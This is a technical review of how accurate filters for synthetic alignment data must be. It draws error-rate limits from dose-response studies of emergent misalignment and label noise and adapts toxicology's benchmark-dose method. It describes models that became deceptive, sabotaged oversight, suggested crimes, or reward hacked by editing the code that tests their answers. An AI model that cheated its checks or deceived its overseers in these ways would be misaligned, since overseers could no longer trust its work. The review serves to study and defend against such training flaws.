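# How accurate filters for synthetic alignment data must be: deriving error rates from dose-response evidence

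## What filtering synthetic alignment data involves

Synthetic alignment data is training text that a language model has written to teach a model, often a later version of itself, to behave as its developer intends. Developers used to rely mainly on people to write example answers, or to read two answers and mark the better one. That work is slow and expensive. Language models now produce much of this material, as conversations in which an assistant acts well, stories about decent AI characters, or pairs of answers with one marked as better.

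The model that generates the data sometimes produces examples of conduct that the developer wants to keep out of the trained model. The developer therefore filters the data before training, but the filter misses some of these bad examples. How many it can acceptably miss depends on how much they harm the trained model's behaviour. Researchers have measured this harm by training models on mixtures of good and bad examples and recording how behaviour worsens as the bad share grows, a relation known as a dose-response curve.

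### Writing and screening the examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produces such data. Claude receives the company's constitution, a long document on how Claude should think, behave and weigh its goals. It also receives a short description of the behaviour that worries the developers, in this case a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude lists relevant principles, invents kinds of situation that would test each one, and writes a user message for each situation. It then rewrites the message to sound more like a real person, and answers it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrites the answer to bring it closer to the constitution. In one resulting conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated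 defences should be able to act with less human sign-off, and the assistant reasons through the trade-off without naming a threshold itself.

Anthropic makes documents in a similar way. Claude proposes about a hundred document types, splits them into several thousand subtypes, drafts documents within each subtype and rewrites the drafts. It then scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and these scores are used to filter the documents. In its instructions, the team asks that every quotation from Claude agree with the constitution, because models "could learn that this is how they behave" from quotations that don't.

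A judge is a language model that grades or rejects examples according to instructions in a prompt, while a classifier is trained to score them. Kutasov and colleagues tried something close to each on about 10,000 transcripts of honeypots, staged situations in which an assistant with a strong goal finds an unethical way to reach it. They first used a judge to check that the assistant had not taken the unethical option, then tried the score of a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers raters favour. The preference model was a worse filter, and they suspect that it was poor at recognising proper behaviour in that setting.

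Judges often work alongside simple text rules. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used Claude Opus 5 to generate, rewrite and score a corpus based on the same constitution. For conversations in which the assistant gives advice, they kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10 for alignment and 8 for realism, thresholds they set after reading a pilot sample by hand. They then used simple rules to remove any text that mentioned Claude or Anthropic, contained unfilled placeholders or repeated itself. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes it as common practice for models to both propose and evaluate the data. Using one model for every job raises the possibility of a blind spot, a kind of flaw that a judge, or every judge in a panel, regularly misses.

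### What counts as a flaw

A flawed example is a training example that shows behaviour the developer does not want the model to learn. Dull or clumsy text is not flawed in this sense, but the same filters remove it too, so the number of rejected examples is not a reliable count of flawed ones. Lowet and Kurzeja started with 4,000 advice scenarios and got 1,960 usable conversations. Much of the loss came from refusals to draft a prompt, mentions of a named AI product, and limits on stock phrases.

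*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives a finer breakdown for synthetic runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A judge screened 4,413 runs and recorded 895 failures for an incorrect or incomplete result, 385 for an unnatural run, 431 because the agent had not genuinely carried out the procedure, and 129 because it had violated the protection on certain files. Only the file violations, about 3% of all runs, are plainly misconduct. Whether the 431 also count depends on whether the developer considers those runs sloppy or faked. Counting every rejection as misconduct would overstate its share several times over.

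Experimenters have used subtly wrong advice more deliberately than any other kind of flaw. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same questions. In one question, a driver asks about dashboard lights that flicker after the car has stood overnight. The correct answer lists a weak battery, a failing alternator or worn wiring as possible causes and recommends seeing a mechanic soon. The subtly wrong answer says that condensation on the gauges is the cause, that the battery recharges itself once the car is moving, and that the problem can wait until the next routine service. It is as fluent and detailed as the correct answer, so a judge that looks only at tone and format will pass it.

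Readers can find other flaws only by checking a response against a written rule. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates training pairs from sets of rules based on OpenAI's published specification for its models. One set includes a rule that the assistant should display big-picture thinking about the user's long-term goals. In a test of that set, the user gives the assistant the role of director of a failing clinic, and a donor offers money if one private patient gets priority. The response puts medical need first, urges openness and suggests other sources of funding. The judge still flagged a minor violation because the response did not connect its advice to the user's longer-term aims. The pipeline uses such a response as the bad half of a pair. If the response were in a set of examples meant to illustrate the rule, few readers would notice the flaw without the rule at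 hand. Some would dispute it even with the rule, because the response does mention the clinic's long-term mission.

A preference pair consists of two responses and a label for the better one, and the label can be wrong even if both responses are harmless. Training on the pair makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one, so a reversed label trains it toward the worse response. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) show in *PADMÉ* how reversals arise. They told a model to act as a good, middling or bad customer-service agent on a criterion such as friendliness, and labelled the pairs according to those instructions. When panels of three people compared 150 of the pairs, the majority agreed with the label in only 73.3% of cases. The model had not always behaved as instructed, or not in a way that people could see. The pairs were made to test automated evaluators, but a developer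 who labels training pairs by the same method runs the same risk.

### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 examples and 500 of them are flawed. A hypothetical filter sorts them as follows.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of flawed examples in the generator's output before filtering, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of flawed examples that the filter removes, 450 of 500, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound examples that the filter removes, 475 of 9,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of removed examples that were flawed, 450 of 925, or about 49%. The 9,075 examples in the "Kept" column go into training. The residual share is the share of these that are flawed,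 50 of 9,075, or about 0.55%.

Flawed examples are the positive class throughout, so a true positive is a flawed example that the filter removes. If sound examples were the positives, the same filter would have a recall of 95%, because it keeps 9,025 of the 9,500 sound examples, but that figure would not measure how many flawed examples get through. The filter wrongly rejects only one sound example in twenty, but sound examples outnumber flawed ones nineteen to one, so more than half of what it discards is sound and its precision is below 50%.

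The PADMÉ data allow the same calculation for a real filter. Two judges examined each pair, and either could veto it. Of the 150 pairs that people checked, 104 survived, and the label matched the human majority for 84.6% of those. In counts, 40 labels were wrong before filtering and 16 afterwards, so about 15% of the surviving labels were still wrong. The judges removed 24 of the 40 bad pairs, a recall of 60%, and 22 of the 110 good ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. These rates are rough because the sample had only 40 bad pairs.

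Published work seldom contains everything the table needs. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching models factual knowledge, reports that a judge removed about 71% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. This gives the judge's recall and a miss rate of 29%, but it doesn't determine precision. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that its judge and a second model agreed on 91% of decisions across 100 runs. Agreement doesn't measure recall, because two judges also agree when they both pass the same bad example.

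### Emergent misalignment

Most of the dose-response experiments measure emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) on narrowly flawed examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice and then answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers measure the effect by asking the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and having a second model judge what percentage of the answers are misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 such questions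 and counted only answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment more tightly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They require that the bad behaviour increase because of the fine-tuning, appear in prompts and content outside the training domain, and reflect a real change in conduct rather than a loss of ability. They also warn that the measured rate depends on the choice of questions, judge and scoring threshold, and that researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment.

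### From a curve to a required accuracy

A developer who wants to know how good a filter must be can reason backwards from a dose-response curve. The developer sets a limit on the harm and finds the largest residual share that stays within it, which is the tolerated share. An estimate of the base rate then shows what fraction of the flaws the filter has to remove. If the tolerated share were 1%, the filter in the table would be good enough, with its residual share of 0.55%. If it were 0.1%, the same filter would let through more than five times too many. The reasoning depends on a chain of premises:

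1. The measured curve applies to the real case. Experimenters choose a model, a training method, a set of test questions and a type of flaw, and they often produce the flaws on purpose. The developer has a different model and worries about flaws that a well-meaning generator makes by accident. Its training set may also contain a great deal of unrelated material.

2. The curve yields a tolerated share. Someone has to state how much harm is acceptable, and the curve has to be precise enough at low shares to show where that limit falls. Experimenters train a finite number of models, so the answer may lie between two measured points or below the lowest of them.

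3. The developer knows the base rate. An error here passes almost directly into the result: if 1,000 of the 10,000 examples had been flawed instead of 500, the filter in the table would have left a residual share of about 1.2%. The relevant rate is that of the text that reaches the filter, after any rewriting.

4. The developer knows the filter's recall, and that recall holds for the flaws that matter. Suppose that 450 of the 500 flawed examples are blatant and 50 are as plausible as the advice about condensation on the gauges. A filter that removes every blatant one and none of the plausible ones has a recall of 90%, exactly as in the table, and every plausible one goes into training.

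5. The dataset's size does not change the tolerated share. A residual share of 0.55% means 50 flawed examples in the table's filtered set and about 50,000 in a set a thousand times larger. If the harm follows the proportion, the two sets are equally safe. If it follows the number, a filter that suffices for the small set can fail badly on the large one.

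## What experiments measured when they varied the share of flawed examples

In most dose-response experiments, researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on each mixture of sound and flawed examples, then give every copy the same test. They usually keep the total number of examples fixed so that differences between copies come from the flaws and not from longer training.

### Wrong code and wrong advice in GPT-4o

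Wang and colleagues mixed correct and flawed examples to estimate how much of a dataset a developer has to verify. Each mixture had 6,000 examples, which were either secure and insecure code or correct and subtly wrong health advice. At low shares of flawed examples, GPT-4o scored zero for misalignment in both series. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers in the health series but not until 75% insecure code in the code series. The researchers don't treat 25% as a safe limit, because data-poisoning experiments in 2023 had already changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

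Some of the gap between the two series probably comes from the test. A model trained on code tends to answer ordinary questions with code, and the grader doesn't count code as misaligned. Models trained entirely on insecure code also scored lower than models trained entirely on bad advice. The 75% figure may therefore overstate how much insecure code the training data can contain before a model becomes misaligned.

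Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, and interpreted each feature from the texts that activate it most. They named one feature "toxic persona" because it responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In the mixtures, this feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or wrong health advice, although the misalignment score was still zero.

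The rise at 5% may be the start of a change that later shows up as bad conduct, or it may happen in any model that sees a little bad text and have no consequences at that level. Another result from the same team is a reason for caution. A model they trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the standard misalignment questions, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in other tests, and its toxic-persona feature was elevated. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports almost no misalignment on standard questions in GPT-4o trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, but the same models misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data.

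Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested a larger grid of conditions on GPT-4o. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct, from one of four domains: code, finance, health or law. They tested obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers separately in every domain except code, which had no subtle set. They trained three models for each of the 35 combinations and scored every model on 100 questions from its own domain and on the usual emergent-misalignment questions.

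The paper gives contradictory accounts of the smallest doses. The abstract states that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance and not moral alignment". The results section reports insignificant effects on both at those doses, while the discussion reports that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude. The paper's description of its alignment graphs matches the results section, with noticeable misalignment only beyond 75% incorrect data and no effect on alignment from any mixture in code. The order-of-magnitude increase is also less alarming than it sounds because it starts from a low base. The original GPT-4o gave one dangerous answer across four tests of about 100 questions each, so a tenfold increase would be about ten.

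A second problem is that Ouyang and colleagues use GPT-4o without any fine-tuning as the "100% correct" point on every curve. No model in the grid was fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples, so a gap between the 90% and 100% points could come from the remaining 10% of errors or from fine-tuning itself. They conclude that developers may do best to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning, which could be right, but their data can't show that the errors caused the gap. Domingues and colleagues include matched benign controls in their benchmark for emergent misalignment to separate these two causes. The missing control could matter a great deal for competence in the domain, but it probably matters little for misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found none in models that they fine-tuned on correct advice alone.

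### Smaller doses in open models

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested much smaller shares. They mixed wrong medical advice into a general set of instruction-following examples and fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained each model on the ordinary examples alone, a control that Ouyang and colleagues lacked.

One test checks whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise says. With 1% wrong advice in the fine-tuning data, Qwen's honesty score fell 25% below that of the untouched model and more than 30% below that of the control fine-tuned on clean data. At the same dose, Llama's score fell 8% below that of the untouched model. At 2%, it fell 10% below that of the untouched model but about 40% below that of the control, because clean fine-tuning alone had raised the score. The 2% dose therefore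 appeared about four times as harmful when compared with the control.

Their other test counts the cases in which a model's written reasoning is honest but its final answer isn't. The results are less clear-cut.

| Wrong medical advice | Llama 3.1-8B, deception rate | Qwen2.5-7B, deception rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% (clean control) | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | not reported | 22.8% |
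| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | not reported |

Hu and colleagues infer thresholds of about 30% for Llama and 2% for Qwen from these figures. The percentages are consistent with about 180 answers per model, so the step from 18.9% to 22.8% is a difference of seven answers, which chance often produces in samples of that size. The rise in Qwen is more believable at 5% and above, where three neighbouring doses agree. Llama's threshold is doubtful because its deception rate at 50% fell back to within about a point of the control.

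*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the same Shanghai laboratory, also finds that a 1–5% share of flawed examples induces substantial dishonesty, and that lowering the share from 50% improves honesty only marginally. These findings agree with the honesty scores of Hu and colleagues, but they are hardly independent confirmation.

Some models barely respond to flawed examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. They also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the task itself. The effect therefore depends on the length of training as well as the share of flawed examples,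 and a curve measured after one pass through the data may not hold after three.

In an exploratory test with bad medical advice on Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, internal measures shifted at lower shares of bad data than answers did, as Wang and colleagues had also found. The experimenter trained small add-on modules on mixtures with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% bad advice, then compared the activations in one layer of each model with those of a model trained only on good advice. The activations had moved 28% of the way to those of the fully bad model at 5% bad advice, and 45% of the way at 10%. When language-model judges read the answers to 400 open-ended questions, they flagged a meaningful share only in the models trained on 100% bad advice. After an automated search for more revealing prompts, the judges began flagging answers at 50%.

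This is weak evidence because one person ran the experiment on a very small computing budget, with one kind of bad advice and two small models of a kind that often resists emergent misalignment. The search favoured prompts that separated the models trained on bad advice from the clean one, so the improved threshold of 50% may partly reflect a fit to those models. The drift figures come from comparison with a single clean model, so they don't show how far two clean models would drift from each other.

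Two further results make the share of flawed examples harder to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models trained only on bad financial, medical or sports advice with models that also saw unrelated chat data. The added data reduced misalignment slightly at most, and the type of bad advice mattered far more than the mixing. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick and lasting recovery largely disappeared. They didn't test mixtures, but the same problem could distort a dose-response curve. If sound answers are three times as long as flawed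 ones, a mixture with 25% flawed examples has only 10% flawed text.

### Subtle and obvious flaws

Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than after training on obviously wrong advice. At least part of this difference comes from how they graded responses. Models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave satirical or absurd responses, which the grader classed as incoherent and the researchers replaced with new samples before scoring. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend illegal actions than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

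In Ouyang and colleagues' grid, when most of the data was wrong, subtle errors damaged alignment more than obvious errors did in finance and law, but not in health. The effect of subtle errors also faded faster as the share of correct data grew. But with large amounts of wrong data, models trained on subtle errors were more competent in the domain than models trained on obvious ones.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama on datasets made up entirely of correct, subtly flawed or severely flawed examples, then measured its rate of deception. In medicine, the rate was 22.2% after correct data, 29.4% after subtle errors and 34.5% after severe errors. In mathematics, the corresponding rates were 24.0%, 24.3% and 31.1%. In code, the rate was higher after subtle flaws (31.6%) than after severe ones (26.8%), and was 24.7% after correct data. Several of these differences could be due to chance on a test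 of this size. The three studies don't rank subtle and severe flaws consistently, so a developer has little reason to assume that the flaws a filter misses most easily are also the least harmful.

### Reversed preference labels

Researchers have measured fuller dose-response curves for preference pairs, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They reverse a chosen share of the labels and record the win rate, how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a comparison answer. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives average results from ten training runs at each share of reversed labels.

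| Labels reversed at random | Win rate on Anthropic HH | Win rate on UFB |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

On Anthropic HH and UFB, two public sets of preference pairs, the model lost only about five points when 40% of the labels were reversed. Random reversals do little damage because they have no common direction. If 40% of labels are wrong, the correct 60% still outweigh them, leaving a fifth of the original signal. Two older corrections, which build an assumed error rate into the training formula, did no better than plain DPO at 40%, to within about a point.

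The slope also depends on the test. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), raising the share of reversed examples from 0% to 20% and then 40% lowered DPO's win rate from 80% to 77% and then 70% in one comparison. In another, the win rate fell from 51% to 40% and then 29%, and with 40% of examples reversed the model lost more often than it won.

People and models make more labelling mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so real errors aren't random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) imitated this by reversing labels more often for pairs with similar reward scores. The model trained with DPO beat the model from before preference training in 68.7% of comparisons when the average error rate was 20%, but in only 56.4% when it was 40%. This 12-point drop is far larger than the two or three points in the table, though the results aren't exactly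 comparable because the models and comparison answers differ.

Methods that handle random errors well can also fail when the errors push the model in the same direction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels based on answer length, so that the errors taught the model to prefer shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, a method designed for noisy labels performed worse than plain DPO. A real generator's flaws probably resemble this case more than the random one, since a single model tends to repeat its mistakes.

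Most of these tests measure answer quality, not whether a model has become deceptive or malicious. *CompassDPO* (2026) comes closer to testing alignment because it reversed up to 30% of 30,000 safety preferences. Every method it tested got worse as the reversed share grew, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to the reversals. Flat curves for helpfulness therefore don't justify a looser error limit for safety data.

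### Synthetic documents

There is much less evidence for documents, such as the essays and stories that Anthropic generates from its constitution. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) as compatible with being a well-aligned AI. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reward hack on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

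Because the whole corpus pushed in one direction, the experiment doesn't give a curve for a corpus in which a small share contradicts the rest. A developer who filters constitution-based documents has to use a curve from experiments with conversations. That is a large extrapolation, because documents describe how an assistant behaves while conversations show it behaving, and a model may learn from the two at different rates. The weak effect of 56,000 documents suggests that a few flawed ones might also do little, but that guess is too uncertain to base a limit on.

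### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Flaws can enter through the examples given to the model beforehand or through the checker's scores.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model can solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the code that tests its answer. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 worked examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheats, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models trained on a larger share of cheats began cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares. With 5% cheats, the rate levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, while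 with the larger shares it reached 45–52% in these two models.

The experiment included no control arm fine-tuned on 2,000 clean examples. This matters because Qwen2.5-3B seems to have learned the honest solution as well as the dishonest one from the worked examples. With reinforcement learning alone and no prior fine-tuning, it learned to cheat about 60% of the time, more than after any of the three doses.

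The same researchers also tested a lower dose by accident. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which the filter missed because it relied on the test that the cheats had altered. Models fine-tuned on this set had a cheating rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, so a measurement at that point would have shown almost no harm. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, although neither had learned to cheat without the contaminated examples. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

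Errors in the checker produce quite different curves. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They inverted the results for each group of attempts at one problem with a set probability. The model trained without inversions earned an average reward of 0.890 out of 1. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the loss stayed within one percentage point, and at 30% it was about two points. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. The researchers warn against treating 20% as a tolerance limit, because their uncertainty range at that level runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

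Training compares the attempts within a group, so an inverted group teaches the model the exact opposite of what it should learn. If a share *p* of groups is inverted, the average training signal shrinks to (1 − 2*p*) times its original strength, which is 60% at *p* = 20% and zero at *p* = 50%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalises this to *J*, the share of correct answers that the checker rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. The model learns when *J* is above zero and unlearns when it is below. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

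The theory leaves out differences between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* was still 0.4. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance for noise may partly be specific to Qwen models.

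Wrong answer keys steadily lower a model's accuracy when they match mistakes it already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe threshold for such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests, fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%.

The worst results come from errors that a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. Accuracy settled at 64.3% when that feature was the opening "Certainly", and fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when it was the word "python". With a checker that accepted numbers close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers that it rewarded rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Here the experimenter sets only the starting dose, and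 the model raises it during training.

### The shapes of the curves

If the effect is proportional to the share of flawed examples, a 10% share produces 10% of the full effect. Random label reversals in DPO come close to this. On UFB, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered the win rate by about a tenth of a point at every dose. Wrong answer keys in mathematics fit less closely, with 15% of the full damage at a 10% dose. Hu and colleagues had simulated users talk to Llama and rate its replies, then trained Llama on the highest-rated conversations, and the resulting curve was also roughly proportional. The deception rate was 27.9% when no users had harmful leanings, and 30.5, 28.8, 33.5 and 36.5% when 10, 20, 50 and 100% of them did. These are shares of users, and the share of flawed conversations among those selected for training could be higher or lower.

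Saturating curves rise steeply at small doses and then flatten. Activation drift in the Llama exploration followed this pattern, reaching 28% of the full effect at a 5% dose. Qwen2.5-7B's deception rate did too, though with more noise. Its increase over the clean control at 5% wrong advice was already more than four-fifths of the increase at 20%. The final cheating rate of Llama-3.2-3B also fits, since it had levelled off by the lowest dose. On such a curve, a filter that halves the number of flaws reduces the effect very little unless there were few to begin with.

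Threshold-like curves stay flat and then rise. The rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4o follows this shape in Wang and colleagues' data and Ouyang and colleagues' graphs, though the share of flawed examples at which it rises varies from 25% to beyond 75%. Inverted rewards in programming also produce this shape, but for a different reason. Correct rewards cancel out the wrong ones until the wrong ones become nearly as common, whereas the wrong answers in a misalignment experiment all push the model in the same direction.

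The flat part of a misalignment curve may be partly a result of how answers are scored. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that language models can seem to gain abilities suddenly because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores. Rao and colleagues raise the same concern about misalignment. They follow the common practice of counting an answer as misaligned only if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. If a model's answers fell from 90 to 40 for alignment, none of them would count as misaligned. The toxic-persona feature and the activation drift are measured without a cut-off, and both changed when 5% of the examples were flawed.

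The lowest shares of flawed examples tested in these experiments range from 1% to 20%, and most of the better-measured curves begin at the upper end of that range. The hypothetical filter that cut the flawed share from 5% to 0.55% would leave a share lower than any of these.

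## How a tolerated share is read off a curve

Let *f*(*p*) be the rate of bad responses from a model whose training data has a residual share *p*. The tolerated share is the largest *p* for which *f* stays within a limit *L* at that share and every smaller one. The developer has to choose *L*. Most measured curves start above the shares that a good filter leaves, so they seldom give the tolerated share directly, and the developer also has to choose what to assume about *f* between zero and the lowest tested share.

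The condition about smaller shares is needed because harm sometimes falls as the dose rises. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o models what they would want if granted one wish. The rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then declined by more than the differences between training runs could explain. A developer who tested only the higher share would have missed the peak and could have set the limit too high.

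### The no-observed-effect level and the benchmark dose

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use animal studies to set limits on chemicals in food. The animals receive a few fixed doses, and people usually take in far less than the lowest of them. Regulators traditionally started from the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose at which a study detected no harm. They divided it by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people and for gaps in the data. In Wang and colleagues' health-advice series, the equivalent would be the highest tested share below 25% at which GPT-4o scored zero.

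The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now prefers a different starting point. Its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) explains that a no-observed-effect level must be one of the doses tested and takes no account of how steeply the curve rises. The level also depends on the number of animals. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%, compared with 7% if none of 50 does. A small study therefore tends to miss more harm than a large one and to report a higher "safe" dose.

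The harm at such a dose is also unknown and often considerable. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, puts the average effect at no-observed-effect levels close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes such as the presence of a tumour.

To find a benchmark dose, an analyst first chooses a benchmark response, a small but measurable increase in harm over the background rate in untreated animals. The analyst then fits a curve to the results at all doses and finds the dose that produces this increase. Regulators start from the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A small or noisy study has a wide interval and so yields a lower starting point, whereas the older method rewarded such studies with a higher one. Because a benchmark dose corresponds to a stated amount of harm,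 regulators can also compare it across studies.

The method needs data in which the response changes enough with dose to fit a curve. EPA keeps the older approach for cases that no curve can describe, such as a study in which every dosed group shows the maximum response. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate in *Countdown-Code* was about 80% at all three doses, which is close to that case.

A benchmark dose lies within or near the tested range, so regulators still need a rule for lower doses. Where EPA expects harm to be proportional to the dose, it draws a straight line from the benchmark dose's lower confidence limit down to the background rate. Otherwise it divides that limit by uncertainty factors. It long assumed proportionality for cancer, partly because a single mutation might start a tumour and partly because a chemical might add to a process that already causes tumours. For other harms it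 assumed a threshold below which there is no harm. It now tries to base the choice on how the chemical acts in the body.

Developers can't yet do the same for training data, because researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at a 5% dose, which is weak evidence against a true threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose a model trained entirely on flawed examples gives bad responses 20% of the time, and models trained on mixtures with up to 10% flawed examples gave none in testing. The developer will accept bad responses at most 0.1% of the time.

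On a straight line through zero, *f*(*p*) = 0.2 × *p*. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives *p* = 0.005, a tolerated share of 0.5%. A developer who believes in a threshold would instead look at the clean results and tolerate 10%. The two answers differ by a factor of twenty only because the rules for low doses differ.

Both readings are hard to reconcile with the data. Suppose the developer tested the 10% mixture with 44 questions, the number Wang and colleagues used, and sampled ten answers to each. The straight line predicts that 2% of answers would be bad at that share, or about nine of the 440. If the line were right, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 7,000, so the true curve must lie below the line there.

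The threshold reading has the opposite fault, because it assumes that a model is clean if its sample is clean. If the true rate of bad responses is *r*, the chance that all 440 answers are clean is (1 − *r*)⁴⁴⁰, which is still 5% when *r* is 0.68%. A clean sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.7%, which is seven times the limit, so a 10% share could pass with a rate well over the limit.

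The developer can combine the two by drawing the line from the highest harm rate consistent with the test results. A line from 0.68% at a 10% dose down to zero harm at zero dose crosses the 0.1% limit at a dose of about 1.5%. EPA describes similar proposals that statisticians made around 1980. Such methods suit curves that start shallow and steepen. If the curve instead rises quickly and flattens below a 10% dose, the harm could exceed 0.1% at a dose smaller than 1.5%. It would still stay below about 0.7%, provided that the curve never falls as the dose rises.

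Without the clean test at 10%, a curve that flattens early would be a much greater danger. Suppose the developer had tested only the fully flawed data, and the true curve reached half its height at a 5% dose. The 0.1% limit would then be reached at a share of about 0.02%, roughly a twentieth of the share the straight line implies. A straight line is therefore a cautious choice only when the true curve bends upward.

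More testing reduces the need for any rule. About 3,000 answers at the 10% dose, none of them bad, would lower the upper limit to 0.1% and justify a tolerated share of 10% outright. The developer should sample more than that, because a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would produce 3,000 clean answers only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few bad answers and still confirm that the rate is low enough.

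These calculations treat every answer as an independent draw, which makes the test look stronger than it is, because misalignment can cluster on particular questions. One GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on harmless conversations misbehaved substantially on two of eight questions. In the extreme case, where a model answers each question the same way every time, 440 answers to 44 questions carry no more information than 44 answers. The test could then rule out bad behaviour only if it affected more than about 6.6% of questions of that kind.

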